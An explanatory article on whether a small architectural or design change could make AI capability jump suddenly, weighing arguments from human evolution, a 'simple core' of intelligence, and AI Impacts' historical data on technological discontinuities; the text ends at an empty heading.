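# Whether small architectural changes could make AI capability jump, and how the meaning of "AGI" shapes the debate

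## What would count as a jump from a small design change

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become steadily more capable, partly because developers have spent more money training larger systems on more computers, and partly because designs and methods have improved. Researchers disagree about how much a single design change could add. Some expect that a modest change, perhaps one that takes little work to find, will make AI systems far more capable almost at once. Others expect progress to stay gradual, because it has so far come from many small improvements combined with growing resources. Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several meanings. Which meaning people use affects both whether they see a leap and when they predict AGI will arrive.

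The disagreement matters first because it affects how much warning people would expect to have. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a debate between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, describes both cases. If progress is gradual, people have time to test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board. If it is sudden, people will have little warning, and more of the preparation has to be right beforehand.

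Planning that extrapolates from trends also depends on the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. This lets the researchers prepare for improvements they can foresee by extending present trends, rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. They accept that the plan gets more expensive as progress gets less predictable, and that adequate protection becomes economically infeasible if progress is entirely unpredictable. They consider sudden gains tolerable if they are rare, don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success, and stay within a narrow skill, since the model's other weaknesses then still limit what it can do in practice.

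### The parts of an AI system

Most current AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The network's abilities result from this training and are not programmed by hand.

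A network's *architecture* is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect, as distinct from its size, data and training procedure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading models use the transformer architecture. A transformer's layers use attention, a mechanism that helps the network pick out the words that matter most for the meaning of a sentence. Many earlier language systems used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer is a change of architecture, while making a transformer twice as large changes only its size.

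The *training recipe* covers the other choices in training: the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage), and the split of computing power between a bigger model and more data. One well-known change of recipe came with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Its developers found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, a smaller model trained on more text did better than a larger model trained on less. They changed the split and left the architecture essentially as it was.

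A *harness*, also known as scaffolding, is the software around a trained model that feeds it inputs, keeps or discards its earlier work, and carries out its actions. For example, a program that gives a chatbot a web browser and a file for notes is a harness. A harness can change what the whole system achieves without changing any of the model's weights.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about three years to complete a training run of 10²³ FLOP, and a thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take a little over a day.

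A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. For a language model the error concerns the next piece of text. A common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where L is the error, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times more compute then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 percent. The gains are steady and predictable, and each one costs ten times as much as the last.

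A fitted scaling law holds for one design and one training recipe, so a design change can make extrapolations from it wrong. A newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI describes two ways a better method can move the curve. It may shift the whole curve, reducing the compute needed for the same result by the same factor at every scale. This factor is called the method's compute-equivalent gain. Or it may make the curve steeper, so that the reduction grows with the size of the training run. The DeepMind researchers say that a radically different training technique would probably follow its own scaling law, which could start well above the existing one. They think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

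### What "small" can mean

A design change can be small in length, cost or time, and people on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings without saying so.

Code length is the easiest test of smallness for a design change to pass. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, which, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), fits the complete algorithm for training and running a GPT-style language model into 243 lines of Python. By this measure almost every change to a language model is small, including changes that took large teams years to find. The 243 lines also contain none of the abilities of a finished model, which are stored in the weights and appear only after training on a great deal of data. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to the resources it requires or the capability it adds.

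One way to measure the size of a design change is by the labour and computing power needed to find it and make it work. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about a hypothetical kind of AI different from today's language models, estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of research. The essay contrasts this with the published scenario *AI 2027*, which it says assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. It acknowledges that its view is unusual and wildly different from what has happened with language models. For language models, even a change that needs little code tends to be expensive to test. A new kind of layer may take ten lines to write, but finding out whether it helps at full scale requires training a large model with it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of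 developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Design changes also differ in how long they take to go from idea to effects in the world. A new architecture generally needs a new training run, and the first stage alone takes weeks or months, whereas a new harness needs no training. The DeepMind researchers single out a troubling case in which someone outside the laboratories discovers a technique that works through ordinary paid access and substantially boosts models already in use. Users everywhere would then have capabilities that no one had tested for safety.

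The fear that AI capability could leap without warning depends on the design change being cheap and quick to test. Evidence that the change could be short doesn't show that it would be either. A ten-line change that only the largest companies could afford to test, over many months and with their staff watching the results, would leave time for a warning.

### A new design without a leap in performance

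An architecture can also be fundamentally different from all earlier ones without producing a visible jump in what the best systems can do.

New approaches often start out worse than the mature ones they will replace. Researchers work on prototypes first, and most developers switch only once the new approach is slightly better. The switch therefore raises the best available performance by about as much as an ordinary year's progress. If the new approach has more room to improve, progress may speed up afterwards, but gradually enough for people to notice.

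Scores can also jump without a new design. The DeepMind researchers searched for tasks on which performance rose dramatically with scale and found only a few. One was a set of mathematical word problems on which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, went from failure to success when training compute rose more than tenfold, with no new architecture.

A new architecture could therefore displace the transformer without causing a jump in capability. Anyone who predicts a jump also needs to argue that the new design will already be far ahead of the transformer when it first comes into serious use.

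### Measuring a jump

A jump needs a definition that does not depend on how impressed people are. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that has studied sudden advances in many technologies, supplies one: count how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrive at once. In symbols,

jump in years = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that passed.

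Suppose the best score on a test rises 5 points a year, and then a new system beats the previous day's best score by 20 points. At the old pace, that gain would have taken four years. It took almost no time, so it is a four-year jump. If the same gain had taken a year, it would be a three-year jump.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, then subtracts the time that actually passed so that slow progress over a long gap does not count as a jump. In its example, a measure that has been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. Under this rule, a measure that stalls for a century and then rises to exactly where the earlier trend predicted has not jumped.

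Measuring a jump still takes judgement, because the analyst has to decide what the earlier trend was, and a straight line and a constant percentage give different answers. If the invented score stood at 50 and had been growing by 10 percent a year, the step to 70 would be worth about three and a half years of progress instead of four. When data are scattered or sparse, a new point far from the line may reflect a poorly fitted line more than a change in the technology. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. It also sets aside measures that start at zero, because by this arithmetic the first unit of anything would equal infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses computer chess as its worked example, where ratings in 2007 were a bit over five years ahead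 of their trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit slower trends, such as growth in ship size, better than they suit AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be about seventeen doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A two-year jump would be about tenfold, far below the threshold for a substantial jump, but it could still upset plans that relied on the trend.

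Counting in years, however, does not show what caused the gain. Suppose a company trains its next model with ten times the usual increase in compute, and the score lands four years ahead of trend. This is a jump in calendar terms, but it may be exactly what the scaling law predicts for that much compute. The DeepMind researchers therefore define approximate continuity relative to inputs (compute, research effort and data) and make no assumption about the pace in calendar time. A jump can be credited to a small design change only if the score departs from its trend and the new design beats the old one by a comparable margin when both get the same compute and data.

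### Sudden arrival and fast growth afterwards

"Hard takeoff" can refer to what happens either before or after AI reaches general capability, and Ben Garfinkel (2020) gave the two meanings separate names in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. "Sudden emergence" is a path on which AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until one jump produces extremely capable ones (Issawiki, *Sudden emergence*). "Explosive aftermath" is extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists (Issawiki, *Explosive aftermath*). Whether a small design change could make capability jump is a question about sudden emergence.

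A jump in capability and a feedback loop of AI improving AI can each happen without the other. AI systems might approach the level of human researchers by small steps, take over more and more of the work of improving AI, and so speed up their own development. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, although it could come to look like one from outside. The DeepMind researchers similarly treat automated research as a surge in research effort, which is an input, so capability could rise very quickly over time and still rise smoothly relative to that input. Conversely, *Foom & Doom 1* predicts an extremely sharp takeoff even if no AI ever improves itself, because it expects that very little research would separate a useless system from a superintelligent one.

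Progress can be fast without counting as a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which Christiano expects "merely very powerful" AI to exist before incredibly powerful AI, probably years before. The essay's own definition is looser and counts progress as continuous even if that gap is short, as long as capability rises through it without sudden jumps.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel called sudden emergence "one of the biggest cruxes" in how worried people should be about AI. If progress is smooth, he expects countless training runs and many systems of middling ability over several years, with small mishaps revealing problems before a catastrophe does. In that case, he also expects the line between having AGI and not having it to be blurred or somewhat arbitrary. One reader asked whether a lead of a few months might let one group pull decisively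 ahead. Garfinkel replied that smoother progress makes this harder to imagine, but that he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be before it became plausible.

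## The argument from human evolution and from a simple core of intelligence

People who expect AI capability to leap usually start from human evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes their case that ancestors no more capable than today's chimpanzees evolved, in a geologically short time, into a species with language, art and science that came to dominate the world. Many of the same people also think that intelligence depends on one idea or a few, so whoever finds the last of them gains a great deal at once. This is a separate claim, but its defenders also take much of their evidence from human evolution.

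### From apes to humans

The evolutionary argument has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains are close in design, and little evolutionary time separates them.
2. Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees.
3. The small difference in brain design produced the large difference in achievement.
4. AI developers are looking for something like what evolution found, so a small change in their designs could have equally large effects.

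In AI Impacts' cautious wording of the conclusion, evolution seems to have produced a sudden rise near the human level in what brains enable their owners to accomplish, "if not in intelligence itself", so AI research may produce one too.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) supports the first step with anatomy and genetics. Human brains have a larger prefrontal cortex than chimpanzee brains and presumably many small adjustments, but the overall anatomy has hardly changed. Evolution had little time to change it. In a population of N individuals, a mutation that raises its carriers' average reproductive success by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread to everyone, and has only a 2s chance of doing so. For a 3 percent advantage and half a million individuals, that means about 875 generations and a 6 percent chance. A mutation that helps only in combination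 with another can't start spreading this way until the other is common. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, which is enough time for many independent improvements but not for a complicated new organ.

Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. He doubts that engineers who could build an AI with a chimpanzee's intelligence would struggle to add the rest. He would be astonished if researchers took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and then needed another ninety to match modern humans. His reason is that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

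His evidence, however, is of steady progress. He puts about 3.2 million years between the ape-like *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He reads the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires as a straight line or a slightly accelerating one. That is enough to show, as he intends, that each gain in intelligence was not much harder for evolution than the last, so an AI able to redesign itself could keep improving. But it does not establish that a single design change could cause a jump, because the fossils show no leap in brains to match the leap in what humans did with them. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which credits those achievements to brain design, and on the fourth, which applies the result to AI.

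### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano objects to the fourth step. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee's daily tasks hardly draw on the abilities that later gave humans their advantage, so chimpanzees may be bad at science because they were never selected for it. Once selection favoured those abilities, they could improve quickly because they had barely been optimised before. AI developers, by contrast, want useful intellectual work from the outset.

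AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that if someone had been optimizing for human-like success all along, they could probably have made agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. AI would then pass through many useful but mediocre stages on its way to human level. AI Impacts also doubts the second step when applied to the short-term physical and social success that evolution rewards, where it finds no clear sign that humans surpass earlier hominids by an unusual margin.

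A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* answers that simple changes that make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed, since humans evolved somehow. The commenter sees the open question as whether people would miss the equivalent changes in AI. Christiano's objection works only if developers are already trying to improve whatever matters most. If nobody trains or tests for some important ability, AI systems are in the same position with that ability as chimpanzees are with culture, and a small change could produce a large gain. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about, among other things, how likely a competitive industry is to overlook such a change.

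Yudkowsky gives a different answer in his own paper. He accepts that selection very probably shifted toward brains as hominids came to compete by outthinking each other. In that case, he says, the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from a lot of optimization with steady returns rather than a little optimization with enormous returns. This preserves his claim that returns did not diminish, but it weakens the case for jumps, because the change that produced humans would then have taken a lot of optimization.

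Others avoid the problem of comparing species by comparing people. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* points to Einstein, who saw much deeper connections than an ordinary physics professor without his brain needing three times the training. It infers that, at least in some architectures, small changes to hyperparameters (settings fixed before learning begins) can matter a great deal near genius level. One commenter repeats the selection reply. Evolution had little reason to tune most people for abstract physics, so a lucky setting could make a large difference, whereas developers train AI models for abstract reasoning and have probably already found the good settings. The commenter is unsure which explanation is right. Another says that someone slightly ahead of every rival collects the discoveries that no one else has made yet. Einstein's record would then reflect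 the advantage of being first and reveal very little about how far his ability exceeded that of his colleagues.

### Individual brains and accumulated culture

The third step attributes human achievements to the design of the individual brain, but culture is the obvious alternative explanation. *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* argues that the ability to generalize increases in jumps and that takeoff has a threshold, citing the fact that humans, unlike chimpanzees, took over the world. A commenter replies that an animal goes through billions of learning steps in its lifetime for every step of evolution, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Human culture partly solved this problem by letting people pass on what they had learned. Learning then quickly outpaced evolution, which can be explained without an extreme return on a small improvement in the brain.

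In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the corresponding prediction about AI, that training will produce an inner learner that gains capabilities far faster than the training process can put them in. The commenter gives a reason to agree with him, which is that developers will use their computing power less wastefully than evolution did. Language models also learn from human text, so they begin with much of what human culture has accumulated and can hardly benefit a second time from starting to accumulate it.

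Yudkowsky argues both for and against the cultural explanation. Humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so judging by the Moon landing exaggerates how much better a single human brain is. But he also thinks that culture needed brains capable of using it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly to each other, he thinks they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

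He then asks whether humans have already had most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. People cannot copy a skill from one person to another, and AI systems might be able to, so humanity could be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold. But the first 1 percent could be worth more than the other 99. He imagines a constant population of a hundred million whose success depends on how much thinking it can accumulate. Depending on the assumptions, a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything could not outdo a hundred million who share 1 percent. But he notes that the printing press and the industrial revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is odd if most of the gain from sharing knowledge came long before them.

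He concludes that humans probably crossed some thresholds, but is extremely sceptical that a species this young has crossed all the important ones. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks progress will stop at the human level, but it does not show that the next threshold is close to today's AI designs or that a small change would cross it.

Settling the third step would require separating what a single brain contributes from what it inherits through culture. AI Impacts says its view could change if research showed that individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular cognitive measures, and that this superiority, rather than a new ability to share innovations across a population, accounts for human success. The two explanations are hard to separate in the historical record because general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have appeared at about the same time.

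### Bigger brains or better ones

Even if individual brains explain the gap, size may have mattered more than design. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and, as Yudkowsky himself says, look like scaled-up versions of them. If the extra tissue accounts for most of the gap, human evolution is evidence about what more computing power can do, but provides little evidence about changes in architecture.

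Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lay in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he would expect humans to have evolved much sooner.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent, and additional thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. But hominid brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. On this account, brains became larger and better designed together, and each change made the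 other more valuable. He admits that the argument gives only the direction of the effect, not its magnitude.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests another reason why brain enlargement took so long. Rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights, but to get from rats to humans, evolution needed a large amount of genetic code to grow blood vessels that supply oxygen and to prevent brain cancer. A researcher "can just change one number" and perhaps buy more chips. If the commenter is right, the delay reflects the biological difficulty of supporting a large brain, and Yudkowsky's inference from it fails.

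Differences among living people do not establish how much brain size contributes to intelligence. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, but childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than others without being superintelligent, so a modest enlargement alone does not produce a leap. Measuring how brain size relates to particular skills across primates would help more, and AI Impacts says it would want to know how human brain size relates to important skills.

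Even if brain size strongly affects intelligence, that would not make a leap in AI likely. AI Impacts points out that if adding hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of performance. They would get a sudden gain only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for example because a new algorithm made far better use of their existing hardware. Anyone who predicts a jump on the basis of brain size therefore also has to assume a discovery of that kind.

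### A few insights or many tools

AI Impacts calls the second argument "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people may discover it in a few steps, perhaps one. If it is also valuable, each step must bring a lot of progress. So if intelligence is simple and nobody has found the algorithm yet, finding it should cause a jump.

*Secret sauce for intelligence*, an Issawiki page, explains the disagreement with an analogy. Intelligence might be a single technology, like a car, which one group can specialize in building. Or it might be like a city, a collection of separate things under one name that nobody can specialize in as a whole. The page also distinguishes two versions of the idea that one last piece is missing. The piece could be a major breakthrough, or it could be a "missing gear", a minor design tweak that makes everything else work. The human-chimpanzee comparison could support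 either version.

The human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information, which is one piece of evidence for simplicity. Only part of that concerns the brain, so the genome limits how much evolution can have built into a human mind before it starts learning. As with microgpt, though, a short recipe may still need a lot of computing power, and it may take a long time to find.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the simple core in a long blog debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book. Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. In Astral Codex Ten's account of his view, people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each becomes a starting point for others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. He cited research on economic and ecological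 innovation, which found that the vast majority of innovation consists of small gains. A related argument on the Issawiki page is that key insights have played a small part in the history of AI compared with accumulated content.

In later statements quoted on the Issawiki page, Hanson explains where the two men disagree. He agrees that if one or two unexpected insights are enough for a very general and far more capable AI, a small team might find them and stay ahead long enough to make a big difference. But he disagrees about how many key insights there are and how lumpy their effects would be. He also considers a hybrid view, in which researchers collect simple, general tools until the last one completes the set and puts its discoverers ahead of the rest of the world. He disagrees with that too, though he grants that neither view "can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

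In 2016, Hanson proposed a test for those who think AI is unusually lumpy. They could build a dataset of software projects and innovations, and show that some group of AI programs brings larger and more general gains than other software. Until someone produces such evidence, the general record of innovation favours his view, and Yudkowsky needs a specific reason to treat intelligence as an exception. Human evolution was meant to be that reason, so the doubts about culture and selection matter here too.

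Even if intelligence were simple, that alone would not be enough reason to expect a jump in AI capability. AI Impacts notes that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused discontinuities. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even among innovations, and if very simple innovations often caused discontinuities. It also allows that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the single algorithm behind intelligence. Progress would then depend mostly on hardware and tuning, which people usually expect to bring gradual gains.

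### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made the most detailed recent version of the simple-core argument in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. There he estimated 0–30 person-years of research between irrelevance and superintelligence. He thinks large language models lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that researchers are making up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and labour.

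Byrnes's evidence for a simple core of intelligence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. With this one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has discovered it.

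He expects the algorithm to need very little training compute. He notes that LSTMs and transformers already follow different scaling laws, and he considers today's scaling laws irrelevant to a very different algorithm. Based on his reading of what the brain computes, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. With GPT-4 as his comparison, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete in under eight months. In practice, he expects researchers to use ten or more data-centre chips and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks.

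He does not defend the compute figure in the essay. A commenter estimates the computation of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about fifteen times his figure, and says that this much computing cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Even $200,000 is a small expense for the largest AI companies. But the estimate is for an algorithm that already learns as efficiently as a brain, and the first working version might be far less efficient.

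Byrnes's reasons for expecting so little research are separate from his reasons for expecting little compute. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which quickly makes them useful but, he thinks, keeps them close to existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to develop its abilities without that help. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. Every obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also stop a brain-like AI from doing intellectual work that language models cannot do, so he expects most of the research to be finished by the time it can do such work.

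After that, Byrnes expects quick gains from more artificial neurons, higher speed and copies that share what they learn. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* suggests the objection that developers could use such advantages earlier, to make up for weaknesses in a less capable system. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took years to remove and, in the meantime, let AI become impressive but not superintelligent. He cannot think of such a bottleneck, and adds that researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He therefore thinks AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and that a single training run might be enough.

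Commenters on the essay suggest bottlenecks. One expects the first working version to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient with compute than the brain. Developers would run it on huge clusters, where it could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. They might also combine it with language models, making its gains part of the existing trend. The same commenter says that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but took many years of research to reach their present level. This is strong evidence against inferring quick progress from a simple core, because language models are the only general-purpose AI method whose development people have observed.

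The AlphaZero comparison also suggests a less sudden jump when the commenter quantifies it. Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range. For AlphaZero's method, the commenter estimates that ten times more compute raised playing strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely human players differ in skill. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would then take about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI systems that are matching top humans, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times more compute.

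Another commenter argues against Byrnes that the brain probably combines many innovations that help on their own, because evolution works by small steps and each has to be useful. If there are twenty such innovations, researchers who find only some of them might build an AGI that is incredibly expensive, or one about as capable as an unskilled human, and then spend years looking for the rest. Byrnes answers that an AI with essential parts missing would not yet do anything that language models cannot, so it would still count as irrelevant. A third commenter defends him by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing runs until the last piece is in.

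Byrnes's answer depends on his starting point, because he counts the research from when the new AI does impressive things that language models cannot. As language models improve, the new method must develop further to reach that point, so more of its development happens while it still looks irrelevant. Someone who follows only the best available system could then see a sharp jump even if the new method had improved steadily for years with little notice. The jump would be real in the sense that it came with little warning, but it would not show that a small change in the new design had caused it.

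Some readers doubt that the cortex holds the missing algorithm. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader adds that several recent alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly surpassing it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, would look for the missing part there. In that case, AGI might be a language model with additions, and developers could test each addition against systems they already understand.

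Byrnes has kept to his view. In July 2026 he added a note to the essay saying that the popular account of language models, in which many algorithmic improvements add up over the years, is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the account is true, he thinks this is because language models depend on data and compute in a way that brain-like AI would not. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he also discusses a "qualitatively different next-generation AI".

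His whole case depends on language models never reaching superintelligence by themselves, which the essay states as a belief without arguing for it. He expected the answer to come "quite soon". He says, for example, that they will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, so a language model that did this would be strong evidence against his view. Evidence in his favour could come from a much smaller experiment. If a brain-like algorithm can learn as efficiently as he expects, a small version should learn far more than a transformer from the same data and compute, and a few researchers with ordinary hardware could show it.

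## The argument from the history of technology and from competition

The history of technology offers many more cases than human evolution, which is a single case whose causes are disputed. Researchers can therefore count how often a new design put a technology far ahead of its trend. Those who expect gradual progress in AI argue that such jumps have been rare, and that this is because people competing to improve something find most of the easy improvements early.

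### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in technological progress. It gathered around ninety suggestions from readers and friends, through questions on Facebook and Quora, and by offering a bounty. Its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. They then looked for quantities with a usable historical record, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and left out many suggestions for lack of data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas.

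How far a technology appears to jump ahead of trend can depend on the choice of trend line. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of trend. But the British warships that the researchers used for comparison had been growing at an accelerating rate. If the trend includes that acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

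Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least 100 years. Many of these trends were noisy or had few data points. When the researchers counted only clear departures from an established trend, they found jumps of at least 100 years in 12 of the 38. Ten events produced all of these jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one.

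| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
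| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

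Most of these events don't resemble small design changes. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* existed because a famous engineer thought it would be good, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload and could only hit targets the size of a city. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun long before any army wanted one.

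The closest match is the superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. In 1986, physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvins, roughly the limit that theory then allowed. A year later, a related ceramic with yttrium in place of lanthanum superconducted at over 90 kelvins. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, so changing the ingredients brought 140 years of progress at that rate. The jump came when researchers had tried very few materials in the new family opened up by the 1986 discovery.

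### Nuclear weapons and AlexNet

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a sudden technological advance. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, the figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2, or one doubling every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. With more exact values for the earlier explosives, AI Impacts gets about seven thousand years.

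The same bomb was not a clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost a little over $10,000 a ton in 1920, while an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bombs, among the nine built by 1946 raises that figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not a finished bomb.

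Grace lists several possible causes of the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than chemical reactions do. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A bomb was already worth a huge effort by the time anyone understood that it was possible. The chain reaction also works only above a minimum amount of material. AI Impacts thinks the energy gap explains the size of the jump better than the chain reaction does.

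Physics may not explain all of the suddenness. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant points out that developers also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production, though another rejects this kind of explanation. Either way, the bomb is poor evidence that a small design change can cause a jump, because it needed both a new source of energy and an enormous industrial project.

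AlexNet, a neural network, is a counterexample from AI. It won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. The best entries had mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, its 9.4-point gain would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend.

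That calculation treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that cutting an error rate from 50 to 49 percent is probably easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. On a logarithmic scale, which counts equal proportional cuts in the error rate as equal progress, AlexNet was four years ahead of the trend, and on a scale of one divided by the error rate, it was six years ahead. None of these figures reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and all depend on a trend based on just two contests.

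### From selected cases to a base rate

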